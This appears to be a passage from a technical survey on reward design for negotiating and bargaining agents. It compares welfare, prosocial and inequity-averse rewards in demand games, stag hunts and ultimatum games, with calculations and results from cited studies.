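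By the same rule, a shared reward can get a pair out of a bad equilibrium that selfish learners drift into. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 3 each if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter gets 1 and his partner gets 3. Hunters paid their own catch end up hunting hares, because a stag hunter loses too much when the partner errs. If both received the total catch, the potential would be 8 for the stag and 6 for the hares, so the rule would select the stag. But in the demand game, when both learners are paid the sum, all the exact splits have the same potential, so the rule doesn't select one.

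### One policy on both sides

Many experiments train a single policy by letting it play against itself. If the policy always claims the same share x, and x is at most 0.5, both players get x, and the reward is 2x under the sum, x² under the product and x under the minimum. All three are highest at 0.5, and so is a selfish player's own payoff. The two sides get equal shares because they are the same policy, so an even split in this kind of self-play is no evidence about which reward was used.

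Symmetry guarantees equal average payoffs, but not an efficient deal. Suppose the policy has learned to claim 0.7 with probability 2/7 and 0.3 otherwise. When it plays itself, the two payoffs sum to 0.714 on average. Claiming 0.5 against it would lower that to 0.571, because the deal fails whenever the other player claims 0.7, and 0.2 goes unclaimed whenever the other player claims 0.3. No other claim does better than 0.7 or 0.3, so the policy stays there, and each player averages 0.36 instead of 0.5. A policy can get stuck in a similar way when the reward is the product of the payoffs.

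Guy and colleagues come close to testing symmetry in the plain demand game. The second term of their reward is minus the distance between the total claimed and the surplus. When this term has full weight, both players receive the same reward and every exact split scores the same. In one set of simulations, each player modelled the other from its past demands. They divided 10 Czech crowns a round for 60 rounds, both starting from a demand of 3. On average, their claims were compatible in 92 percent of rounds. No player earned more than 310 of the 600 crowns available at any combination of weights. Nothing in the reward favours equality at any weight, so the players' identical design and starting point are the likelier cause.

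### A contract negotiation

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent has a private whole-number value for each clause. Its positive values add up to 12 and its negative values to −12. The agents take turns making offers. An agent accepts an offer by repeating it, and the talks fail if there is no deal after 30 offers.

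A neural network decides only how many clauses to change in the other side's last offer. A fixed rule then makes the changes that gain the agent the most points, so even the "prosocial" agents have a selfish component that training can't remove.

A prosocial agent receives its own points if the deal is optimal, meaning Pareto-optimal with a score above zero for both sides, and −0.5 for any other deal. This reward isn't a welfare function either. Selfish agents receive their own points for any deal, and both kinds receive −0.5 if talks fail. A prosocial agent therefore has no reason to prefer an equal deal to a lopsided one if both are optimal, though its reward does penalize the most lopsided deals, which leave the partner with zero points or fewer.

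The table gives results over 30,000 test negotiations, with scores as a fraction of the 12-point maximum. The best achievable average is 0.70 for each side.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Optimal deals | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained together** | | | |
| Prosocial and prosocial | 96.24% | 82.33% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Selfish and selfish | 88.31% | 74.88% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| Selfish and prosocial | 91.90% | 86.74% | 0.73 and 0.55 |
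| **Trained separately** | | | |
| Prosocial (from a prosocial pair) and prosocial (from a mixed pair) | 97.96% | 62.55% | 0.51 and 0.68 |
| Selfish (from a mixed pair) and selfish (from a selfish pair) | 59.00% | 55.81% | 0.42 and 0.48 |
| Prosocial (from a prosocial pair) and selfish (from a selfish pair) | 90.01% | 69.80% | 0.44 and 0.75 |

The prosocial pair had the highest joint score, 1.31 of a possible 1.40, and divided the points almost equally. Those two agents had trained together. When two prosocial agents from different training runs met, they scored 0.51 and 0.68, about as unequal as the selfish pair, so the reward alone does not seem to explain the equality.

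The two selfish agents scored unequally, 0.54 and 0.69, even though the agents in each pair share one network. The network also receives a label for which agent it is playing, and that was enough for them to take on different roles. Sunder and colleagues explain that two stubborn agents would never agree, so one has to learn to compromise. The agent that did so got the lower score.

Prosocial pairs sometimes agreed on clauses that were bad for both agents. In one example, they included a clause worth −1 to each side, so they scored 10 and 5 points instead of 11 and 6. A selfish agent and a prosocial one, given the same values, left the clause out. Sunder and colleagues say mixed pairs had the highest share of optimal deals because the selfish agent wouldn't accept clauses that hurt it.

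One agent in the study did receive a true welfare reward. At each turn, this "meta agent" chose which of the four trained agents' offers to make, and its reward was the sum of its own points and its counterpart's. It trained against the same four agents, which were no longer learning. It scored 0.69 to 0.55 against the prosocial agent from the mixed pair and 0.55 to 0.71 against the selfish one from the same pair. The joint scores were almost the same, 1.24 and 1.26, but the meta agent got the larger share in the first case and the smaller share in the second. This is as one would expect, because its reward doesn't depend on who gets the points, so the counterpart's habits settle the split. The meta agent learned to open with selfish offers and become more generous later.

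Sunder and colleagues also had 38 coworkers play three games against each agent, and rewarded them for every game in which they outscored it. The agents from the prosocial pair and the selfish pair both averaged 0.58. The people scored much higher against the prosocial agent, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.44, and reached agreement more often, in 87 percent of games compared with 74 percent. With about a hundred games per agent, small differences don't mean much, but the selfish agent doesn't appear to have gained anything by being more stubborn.

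### Missing experiments on the product and the minimum

The most direct test would train two separate learners on the product or the minimum in a plain demand game, start them from many different claims, and record the claims they settle on. Searches of preprints turned up no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. The calculations above are predictions about simple learners, and nobody seems to have checked them with neural networks.

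Piche and colleagues found that agents trained on the sum earned nearly the maximum in Trust-and-Split, but this doesn't fill the gap, because that game has no poor division where learners trained on the sum can get stuck. Once the players know who has the winning hand, that player raises the total by claiming all ten coins, whatever the other claims, and the other player's best reply is to claim none. Players who each improve their own claims separately reach the best division from any starting point, because the proportional rule gives them something even when their claims clash.

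*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closest to an experiment on the Nash product. It reports on over 100 trained bargaining agents that search ahead before they act, some of which used the product to score positions during the search. The agent with the highest joint payoff and the one with the least inequality had both used it. That is encouraging, but the agents also differed in how they trained and in which past opponents they practised against, so these results can't be attributed entirely to the product. One of the two most competitive agents had used inequity aversion, which one would expect to make an agent fairer.

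In *SA-IGA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) measured the Nash product that their learners reached, but trained each learner on a mixture of its own payoff and the average payoff. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) computes an equilibrium that maximises the minimum of the two players' payoffs, by searching for the point where the set of achievable payoffs meets the line of equal payoffs. The algorithm is given the whole game and sets both players' strategies, so no learning takes place.

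Learners can also be rewarded directly for the desired split. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes learners that receive a separate reward for fairness in a game where one player proposes a division and the other responds. With a weight of 0.8 on fairness, responders stopped accepting low offers, even those produced by the proposer's random exploration. So exploration that helps a pair find an equal split in the demand game can prevent deals when one side has learned to refuse low offers.

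*Incentive-Aligned Vehicle-to-Vehicle Energy Trading via Nash-Integrated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and sets a target price. Electric cars that buy and sell power lose reward in proportion to the square of the distance between their price and the midpoint of the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. The penalty applies only during training. Unlike a shared product, it gives each car a reason to move towards the midpoint even if the other car does not. The designer has to know the right split beforehand, which is easy when the goods have a price and both sides measure their gains in money.

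## Rewards that mix the agent's own payoff with its partner's

A shared welfare reward removes the conflict between two agents only if both train on it, and a designer often controls just one. The designer can still make that agent's reward depend on its partner's payoff, for example through a prosocial weight α, which sets the partner's share of the reward, or through inequity aversion. These two methods lead to opposite behaviour when a counterpart makes a lopsided offer.

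### Dividing a surplus with a prosocial weight

Suppose the agent alone decides how to divide a surplus of 1 that is worth the same to both sides. If it keeps x, its reward is (1 − α)x + α(1 − x), which equals α + (1 − 2α)x. This rises with x when α is below 0.5, so the agent keeps everything, and falls with x when α is above 0.5, so the agent gives everything away. At exactly 0.5, every division earns the same reward. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 to make the agent fairer therefore does not change the division.

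With weight α on its partner's payoff, the agent gives up one point of its own only if its partner gains more than (1 − α)/α points, which is 3 points at α = 0.25 and 1.5 at α = 0.4. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against setting α above 0.5 because the agent may then give up more points than its partner gains, which lowers the total.

An exchange rate is more useful when the two sides value the items differently. In Trust-and-Split, where a coin is worth ten times as much to the winning hand, the player with the losing hand prefers to give up a coin once α, the weight on the partner's payoff, exceeds 1/11, and the player with the winning hand prefers to keep it until α exceeds 10/11. So if both players know the hands, any weight between about 0.09 and 0.91, even a nearly selfish one, leads them to give every coin to the winning hand, which maximizes their total payoff.

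The designer can make α set the split directly by rewarding the agent with logarithms of the payoffs, (1 − α) ln x + α ln(1 − x). The derivative, (1 − α)/x − α/(1 − x), is zero at x = 1 − α, so an agent with α = 0.3 keeps 70 percent. This reward is the logarithm of x^(1 − α) × (1 − x)^α, a Nash product whose exponents can differ, and at α = 0.5 it ranks splits as the ordinary Nash product does. As with the ordinary product, rescaling either side's payoffs doesn't change the ranking.

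A failed deal pays zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding 0.01 to both payoffs keeps the reward finite and only slightly changes the split, so an agent with α = 0.25 keeps 0.755 instead of 0.75. No deal then scores −4.6, compared with −0.67 for an equal split.

All of this assumes that the agent sets both shares. In a demand game it sets only its own. If the partner claims y, the partner gets y whenever the deal goes through, so the partner's part of the reward is the same for every claim up to 1 − y. Claiming less than 1 − y leaves some of the surplus unclaimed and helps nobody. An agent with any α below 1 therefore claims exactly 1 − y, as a selfish agent would, and the logarithms don't change that. (An agent that has to guess y does claim less as α rises, because a failed deal now costs it some reward for its partner's share too.)

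### Why prosocial weights help in a Stag Hunt

Even if prosocial weights don't change the best reply to a known claim, they could still change which equilibrium two learners reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer found this effect in the Stag Hunt. In the version described earlier, two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts hares gets 3, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets 1.

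Peysakhovich and Lerer suppose that each learner estimates the probability p that its partner will hunt the stag, picks the better action given that estimate, and updates the estimate after seeing what the partner did. A selfish learner hunts the stag when 4p + (1 − p) > 3, which means p > 2/3. Placing a prosocial weight α on the partner's payoff makes hunting the stag alone less bad, because the partner still gets 3, and makes hunting hares while the partner hunts the stag worse, because the partner gets only 1. The threshold falls to (2/3)(1 − α), which is 1/2 at α = 0.25 and 1/3 at α = 0.5.

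Two learners who both start above their thresholds keep hunting the stag because each sees the other do it, while two who both start below end up with hares. If each starting belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, two selfish learners both start above their thresholds one time in nine and both start below four times in nine. If one of them has α = 0.5, each case occurs two times in nine. If both do, they both start above four times in nine and both start below one time in nine. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on how quickly each learner revises its belief.

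In some Stag Hunts, a prosocial weight can make hunting the stag the best choice whatever the partner does. This requires that a player hunting hares earn more when the partner hunts the stag than when both hunt hares. If those payoffs are 3 and 2, α = 0.5 is enough. Once a selfish partner learns that the agent always hunts the stag, it prefers the stag too.

So an owner can gain by training an agent on something other than the owner's payoff, even without controlling the other side. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with learning algorithms in a Stag Hunt that paid 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, and varied the loss from hunting alone. Pairs with one prosocial agent (α = 0.5) reached joint hunting almost as often as pairs with two. Results were mixed with more than two players. Making the central agent prosocial in a star-shaped network of five greatly helped the whole group, but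 one prosocial agent had little influence when everybody played with everybody. In a five-player game where the lowest effort determines how well a shared project does, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

They also trained neural networks on grid games with the same structure. In one, a player can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both players 2 points. Having a single prosocial agent helped in this game because that agent often waited and its partner easily learned to wait too. It helped little in a game where the stag chases whichever agent is closer. During early random play, the agent being chased usually ran into the stag without its partner, and so learned to avoid it.

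### Whether the argument carries over to demand games

The Stag Hunt proof relies on both players ranking the two equilibria the same way, but in a demand game the players mostly rank its equilibria in opposite orders.

In a demand game with only two possible claims, 0.7 and 0.3, the pure-strategy equilibria are the two in which one player claims 0.7 and the other 0.3. If p is the chance that the partner claims 0.7, a selfish player earns 0.7(1 − p) on average by claiming 0.7 and 0.3 for certain by claiming 0.3, so he claims 0.7 when p is below 4/7. If he instead puts weight α on his partner's payoff and 1 − α on his own, the threshold falls to (4/7)(1 − α), which is 2/7 at α = 0.5.

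This looks just like the Stag Hunt formula, but it has the opposite consequence for the agent. Suppose a selfish player and one with α = 0.5 both think it 40 percent likely that the other will claim 0.7. The selfish player claims 0.7 and the prosocial player claims 0.3. Each claim is the best response to the other, so as the players observe each other, their beliefs move further apart and the split stays the same. The prosocial weight has selected the equilibrium that gives the prosocial player a lower payoff.

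Peysakhovich and Lerer extend their result to games with more than two actions, but only if every pair of actions forms a Stag Hunt and the only pure equilibria are symmetric. The two-claim game above meets neither condition. They also warn that outside Stag Hunts a prosocial agent may create new equilibria that are bad for itself, and that selfish play is better against a partner who doesn't adapt enough.

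Part of the argument still holds, though, because the players do agree that a failed deal is bad. Suppose two copies of the same policy play the two-claim game and randomise so that both claims have the same expected reward. Selfish copies claim 0.7 with probability 4/7, so they clash in a third of games and average 0.3 each. Copies with α = 0.5 claim 0.7 with probability 2/7, clash in 8 percent of games and average 0.36. The weight therefore raises the pair's payoffs, but if only one side has it, a selfish partner takes the gain.

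The wasteful equilibrium in which both players claim the whole surplus also disappears if either of them has a positive α. If its partner claims 1, such an agent prefers to claim 0 because it then gets a reward of α from its partner's payoff, although the agent's owner still gets nothing.

Real negotiations usually combine elements of both games, because the parties agree that a larger total is better but disagree about how to divide it. In the Centipede Game, a simple example, two players take turns either stopping, which gives the player who stops 75 percent of a pot and the other 25 percent, or passing, which lets the pot grow. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which the pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 a turn. A selfish player who expects the other to stop next should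 stop now, since 30 beats 20. A prosocial player with the same expectation passes on the first turn if α, the weight on its partner's payoff, exceeds 1/6, on the second if it exceeds 0.3, and on the fifth only if it exceeds 0.41. The required weight rises because the fixed growth becomes smaller relative to the pot being divided.

Saponara and colleagues gave eight models profiles of how much weight real participants put on other people's payoffs, then had them play a game in which players take turns to stop or pass as a pot grows. Models with more prosocial profiles were less likely to stop, except on a last turn where passing left both players with nothing. With any profile, the models were generally more likely to stop as the pot grew. The models took these preferences from a prompt and had not learned them from a mixed reward. When they had no assigned profile, their answers to questions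 measuring concern for others changed with the prompt and the order of the options.

### Inequity aversion

Economists developed the second type of reward to explain why people turn down money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. But in the experiments reviewed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), responders often rejected low offers. Most proposers seem to have expected this, because roughly 60 to 80 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent, and only about 3 percent of offers gave less than 20 percent.

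Fehr and Schmidt explain this with a utility function. If player i gets x_i and player j gets x_j, then player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − a · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − b · max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where b is at most a, and b is at least 0 and below 1. The number a measures how much player i minds being behind, and b how much he minds being ahead. The limit on b rules out a player who would burn a dollar just to shrink his own lead.

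The inequity-aversion formula gives the partner's payoff a weight whose sign depends on who is ahead. When player i is ahead, its utility is (1 − b)x_i + b·x_j, a mixture with α = b. When it is behind, its utility is (1 + a)x_i − a·x_j, a mixture with α = −a, so it wants its partner to get less. An agent with b above 0.5 that divides a surplus alone gives to its partner until their shares are equal, then stops because the weight on its partner would turn negative. No fixed α can make it choose exactly half.

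The negative weight also makes the agent refuse low offers. Suppose it must accept a share s below one half or leave both sides with zero. Accepting gives it a reward of s − a(1 − 2s), because the partner gets 1 − 2s more. That reward is at least zero only if s is at least a/(1 + 2a), which is therefore the smallest acceptable share. This threshold is 0.2 at a = 1/3, 0.3 at a = 0.75 and 0.4 at a = 2. It approaches one half as a grows but never reaches it. The agent never refuses a share above one half, since b is below 1.

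The table compares the rewards that three agents get from accepting various shares. Refusing gives all of them zero.

| Share offered | Selfish | Prosocial, α = 0.25 | Inequity-averse, a = b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The prosocial agent has more reason than the selfish one to accept a share of 0.1, because it also gets credit for the 0.9 that goes to its partner. It would even accept a share of zero, which still gives it a reward of 0.25. The inequity-averse agent walks away. Valuing a greedy counterpart's payoff makes an agent easier to exploit, while disliking unequal splits limits how much it can lose in a completed deal.

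Fehr and Schmidt draw the same contrast with a thought experiment. Several proposers make offers to one responder, who may pick any of them. The chosen proposer can then withdraw, which leaves everyone with no gain. Altruistic proposers never withdraw, so the responder takes the highest offer and the outcome is the same as with selfish players. Inequity-averse proposers might withdraw from a deal that gives them much less than the responder, so the responder may prefer a safe offer of 0.5 to a higher one.

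In a demand game, an agent with a = 0.75 still claims 1 − y when its partner claims y, as long as that leaves it at least 0.3. If both players have this reward, the exact splits that remain equilibria give each player between 0.3 and 0.7. If the partner is selfish, the agent gets between 0.3 and 1.

Inequity aversion narrows the range of unequal deals, but it also adds equilibria in which the agents reach no deal. Selfish players have only one such equilibrium, whereas with two inequity-averse agents, any pair of claims that are both 0.7 or higher is an equilibrium in which both get nothing. If both claim 0.8, for example, either could secure a deal by claiming 0.2 instead, but its reward would then be −0.25, which is worse than the zero it gets without a deal.

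The threshold is also only the smallest share the agent will accept. Fehr and Schmidt show that a proposer who knows the responder's a, and whose own b is below 0.5, offers exactly the threshold. A selfish counterpart that knows the agent has a = 0.75 will therefore offer 0.3 and keep 0.7. If it is unsure of a, it may offer more to reduce the risk of refusal.

Refusing an offer also works only if it takes something away from the other side. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market where several sellers bid for one buyer, who takes the best offer. They prove that the buyer gets the whole surplus however much the sellers dislike inequality, because a seller who holds out loses the sale to another. An experiment with nine sellers and one buyer, run in four countries, reached that outcome within about six rounds. An inequity-averse purchasing agent can insist on a minimum share when it faces one supplier,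 but not when it is one of nine agents competing for the same contract.

Inequity aversion can also waste surplus when players value the coins differently. Suppose two agents with a = b = 0.75 play a single round of Trust-and-Split. The agent with the winning hand is ahead, but it values each coin ten times as much as the other does, so it still prefers to keep them all. The other agent is far behind and wants coins both for their value and to narrow the gap. Both claim all ten coins and get five each, as two greedy agents would. Agents with a prosocial weight of 0.1 would give all the coins to the agent with the winning hand and earn nearly twice as much over many rounds.

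### Fair and selfish negotiators against people

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, used the Fehr and Schmidt formula as a training reward and tested the resulting agents in negotiations with people. The two players divided books, hats and balls by typing messages. The pool was worth 10 points to each player, but they valued the items differently, and both got zero if they failed to agree.

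A standard method trains a network to imitate human negotiations, then improves a copy of it by reinforcement learning against the frozen original. About 80 percent of the human dialogues end in a deal, so the original has learned to agree to almost anything, and the copy has no reason to learn to compromise. When two copies trained this way met, both kept repeating their demands until the conversation hit its limit. In one exchange with the original, the copy demanded the hat and all three balls, for 8 points. The original accepted, although this left it with two books that were worth nothing to it. If the copy had taken the books instead of the hat, it would still have scored 8, and its partner would have scored 7. A selfish reward ranks the two deals equally, but the inequity-averse reward with a = b = 0.75 is 2 for the first and 7.25 for the second.

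Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three training partners. The reward was either selfish, with a and b both zero, or fair, with both at 0.75. The partner was the imitation model, or a selfish or fair agent that had trained against the imitation model. All three partners were frozen. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and gave both sides zero. Each agent trained on about 16,000 conversations and then negotiated with 90 to 103 people, who each took part only once and had a better chance of a cash bonus if they did well.

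| Reward | Trained against | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | No deal | Agent's points in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 6.12 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 6.96 |
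| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 6.54 |

Selfish agents averaged more points than fair agents when they reached a deal, 6.79 to 6.28. But people walked away from the two agents with compliant training partners in a fifth to a quarter of conversations, which cancelled the advantage. The agent with a stubborn training partner had received zero whenever neither side gave way, so it learned to make concessions, and people failed to reach a deal with it only 10 percent of the time.

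Chawla and colleagues call this last agent the best of the six. It had the highest joint score, 12.09, but the fair agent trained against a fair partner scored highest for itself, at 6.04. They found no significant differences among the six agents' own points, though with about a hundred conversations per agent and standard errors of around 0.3, a gap of less than about 0.8 would be hard to detect. Against these people, the fair reward did not measurably lower the agent's own score, and it gave partners more, 5.73 points on average compared with 5.16. People were also more satisfied with the outcome and liked the fair agents better.

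In nearly 30 percent of conversations, the person and the agent entered different deals at the end, usually because one of them had made a mistake, and the researchers had to work out the agreed deal by hand. All the participants were Americans whose first language was English. The researchers used a questionnaire to classify them as prosocial or self-interested, and the agents' performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

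The fair reward did much worse when agents negotiated with each other. Chawla and colleagues ran 388 conversations for every pairing, and the two selfish agents that had trained with compliant partners tended to exploit the fair agents. Those two did extremely badly against stubborn agents like themselves because neither side backed down. When the selfish agent that had trained against a selfish one negotiated with any of the others, both sides scored well.

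Agents can be exploited even when their reward penalises being behind, because the formula allows a good deal of inequality. With a = 0.75, the reward from a deal is positive as long as the agent gets more than 3/7 of its partner's points. In one conversation a fair agent accepted a person's opening proposal, which gave it 4 points and the person 8, for a reward of 1. It might have got more by haggling, but the fair agents' conversations averaged fewer than five messages, compared with six to nine for the selfish ones.

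The agent can't calculate its own reward during a negotiation because the network receives only the agent's item values and the conversation. It has to estimate what a deal is worth to its partner. Two of the three fair agents trained against partners that rarely made harsh demands, which probably gave them little practice at refusing. An agent learns to apply the acceptance threshold in its reward only if it can recognise unfair deals and meets enough of them in training.

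### Learners with a separate reward for fairness

In the ultimatum game, a responder can see exactly how unequal an offer is. Simulations of the game also show how much fairness can emerge when the reward includes none. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs that played it repeatedly with Q-learning, each player learning only from its own payoff. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the surplus, and the responder chose one of the same numbers as the least it would accept. Both could base their choices on what happened in the previous round.

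Equal splits dominated when the players learned slowly and weighted future rewards heavily. A responder that raised its minimum from 0.3 to 0.5 lost about a round of income, and in many runs the proposer then raised its offer. In other runs the proposer did not, so the responder went back to 0.3 and the pair settled there. Fast learners and short-sighted ones usually ended up at 0.3. When the low offer was only 0.1, nearly all play became fair, and when it was 0.45, the fair and low strategies were about equally common. This makes sense because a responder that refuses 0.45 gives up nearly as much as it could hope to win.

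The simulations in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* add a second reward to this set-up. Each player gets a bonus r whenever the two payoffs are equal, and keeps separate tables of estimates for money and for the bonus. It chooses the action with the highest weighted total, with weight ω on the bonus and 1 − ω on money. When ω is 0, about 85 percent of offers and demands are for an equal split. As ω and r rise, the share of proposers' offers that equal 0.5 approaches 100 percent.

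With r = 0.2, the responders mostly insist on 0.5 at ω = 0.2. At ω = 0.5, they more often set their minimum at 0.3, and at ω = 0.8 they mostly insist on 0.5 again.

A short calculation reproduces the second change. Accepting a low offer gives the responder a weighted reward of 0.3(1 − ω). Refusing it gives ωr, because both players get zero and that counts as an equal split. With r = 0.2, the two rewards are equal at ω = 0.6, which lies between the lenient setting and the strict one. With r = 0.5, they are equal at about ω = 0.38, and in the simulations a larger bonus did bring on the changes at lower weights. The calculation ignores later rounds, which probably explain why responders are strict when ω is small. At those weights the proposer's reward still depends mainly on money, so it will offer 0.3 if the responder accepts it, and insisting on 0.5 earns the responder more in later rounds.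 At ω = 0.5 the proposer's reward already favors an equal split and it makes low offers only rarely, while exploring, so the responder has little to gain by refusing them.

Unlike the Fehr and Schmidt formula, which gives zero for a breakdown and 0.5 for an equal split, this bonus treats the two as equally fair, so as ω approaches 1 the agent has no reason to prefer a deal. In the simulations, responders at that extreme chose all three minimums about equally often, including 0.8, which led them to refuse equal offers.

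Further simulations rewarded only the responder for fairness. The proposer learned from money alone and could see its own previous offer but not the responder's minimum. When the responder's fairness weight and bonus were small, the pair settled on 0.3, and the fair splits that had appeared without any bonus in the original set-up vanished. As the weight and bonus grew, the responder insisted on 0.5 and the selfish proposer learned to offer it. Rewarding one side for fairness was therefore enough to produce equal splits when the other side was still learning and could get nothing without the responder's consent.

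## What each reward loses to a selfish or greedy counterpart

Suppose a counterpart in a demand game always claims 0.9. An agent that knows this and has learned to maximise its owner's money claims 0.1. So does an agent trained on the sum, the product, the minimum or a mixture with any α below 1, since all of them have the same best reply to a known claim. Only an inequity-averse agent lets the deal fail, and it does so if a, the penalty for being behind, is above 1/8.

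Against this counterpart, the owner loses nothing by training the agent on a welfare reward instead of a selfish one. The extra losses arise when the agent has to choose a claim without knowing its partner's, or decide whether to give way to a partner who might still back down.

### Claiming against an unknown partner

Suppose the agent claims x and its partner's claim is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They reach a deal if the partner claims at most 1 − x, which happens with probability 1 − x. When they reach a deal, the partner gets (1 − x)/2 on average.

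A selfish agent's average reward is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. With weight α on the partner's payoff, the average reward is (1 − α)x(1 − x) + α(1 − x)²/2. For α up to 0.5, this is highest at

x = (1 − 2α)/(2 − 3α).

The best claim is therefore 0.4 at α = 0.25, 0.25 at α = 0.4 and 0 at α = 0.5. The sum ranks outcomes in the same order as α = 0.5, so an agent trained on it claims nothing.

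The average product is x(1 − x)²/2, which is highest at x = 1/3. When x is at most one half, the partner claims less than x in a fraction x of games, and the minimum in those games averages x/2. In another 1 − 2x of games, the partner claims more than x and the deal still goes through, so the minimum is x. The average minimum over all games is therefore x − 1.5x², which is also highest at x = 1/3. An inequity-averse agent's best claim is (1 + 2a)/(2 + 4a + b), or 0.43 when the penalties a and b are both 0.75.

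| Training reward | Agent's claim | What a selfish best responder then takes | Agent's average payoff against the unknown partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Inequity aversion, a = b = 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.246 |
| Mixture, α = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| Minimum | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| Mixture, α = 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
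| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A slightly higher claim earns the agent a little more in every game that still ends in a deal, but it prevents a deal in the few games where the partner's claim had only just fitted. In each of those games, a selfish agent loses x, its own share, while a sum-trained agent loses credit for the whole surplus. The sum-trained agent's loss outweighs its gain at every claim above zero, so it keeps lowering its claim.

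The last two columns differ a lot. Against strangers, an agent with α = 0.25 earns 0.24 a game where a selfish one earns 0.25, so an owner who tested it on them would hardly notice the weight. Against a counterpart that has learned the agent's claim and fits its own to it, the agent earns 0.4 instead of 0.5, a loss ten times as large.

Exploitation loss does not capture this damage, because the α = 0.25 agent also gets only 0.4 from a copy of itself. Its selfish shortfall, measured against the 0.5 that a selfish agent would get, is 0.1. The shortfall is 0.17 for the product and the minimum, and 0.5 for the sum.

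Transforming a reward can change how much an agent claims even if it leaves the ranking of guaranteed outcomes unchanged. An agent rewarded with the square root of the product claims 1/4 instead of 1/3, because the square root makes a lopsided deal worth more relative to an even one. A designer who chose the square root to discourage gambling would also make the agent easier to exploit.

The losses shrink as the agent learns more about its partners. If the partner's claim is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the best claim is 0.35 for a selfish agent, 0.33 for an agent trained on the minimum, and 0.3 for agents trained on the product, the sum or a mixture with α = 0.25. No agent gains by claiming less than 0.3, because a claim of 0.3 is compatible with every claim the partner might make. So the sum-trained agent's worst losses come from not knowing what its partners are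 likely to claim, and an owner who trains it against a realistic range of partners can avoid most of them.

An untrained policy often claims almost at random, so the wide range reasonably describes the start of training. The outcome after that depends on which side adjusts faster. Suppose a sum-trained agent has moved to a claim of 0 and its selfish partner to 0.5. If the partner adjusts first, it raises its claim to 1, and the agent's best reply is to stay at 0. If the agent adjusts first, it raises its claim to 0.5, and neither has a reason to move.

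### What a breakdown costs

Now suppose the agent can see what the counterpart wants. The counterpart demands 0.9, and the agent can either accept 0.1 or insist on an even split and risk getting no deal. The table gives the reward each agent loses if talks break down, both as an amount and as a fraction of what an even split would earn.

| Training reward | Reward at 0.1 to 0.9 | Reward at an even split | Ratio |
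|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Mixture, α = 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The division is necessary because the rewards have different ranges. The product never exceeds 0.25, so for an agent trained on it, a loss of 0.09 is 36% of the maximum reward.

The ratio is also the chance of the counterpart backing down above which the agent should insist on half. Insisting earns the even-split reward if the counterpart backs down and zero if it doesn't. A selfish agent should insist if it thinks this chance is above 20 percent. A sum-trained agent should never insist, because it gains nothing from a more equal split and loses everything if the counterpart is stubborn.

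A counterpart that raises its claim gradually can get more from some agents than one that demands 0.9 immediately. Suppose the counterpart starts at 0.5 and adds 0.1 at a time, and the agent considers each step on its own. The agent can give up 0.1 or keep its current claim in case the counterpart withdraws its latest increase. The table shows how likely a withdrawal must be for keeping the claim to be the better choice.

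| Training reward | 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff or minimum | 80% | 75% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Product | 96% | 88% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Mixture, α = 0.25 | 90% | 89% | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If every agent puts the chance of a withdrawal at 70 percent, the selfish agent stops conceding at a share of 0.3 and the product-trained agent at 0.2, while agents trained on the mixture or the sum can concede down to zero. The product-trained agent gives up the first tenth more easily than an agent trained on the mixture with α = 0.25, but it resists more as its share shrinks, because a deal that leaves one side with nothing has a product of zero. The mixture keeps rewarding the agent with a quarter of its partner's growing payoff.

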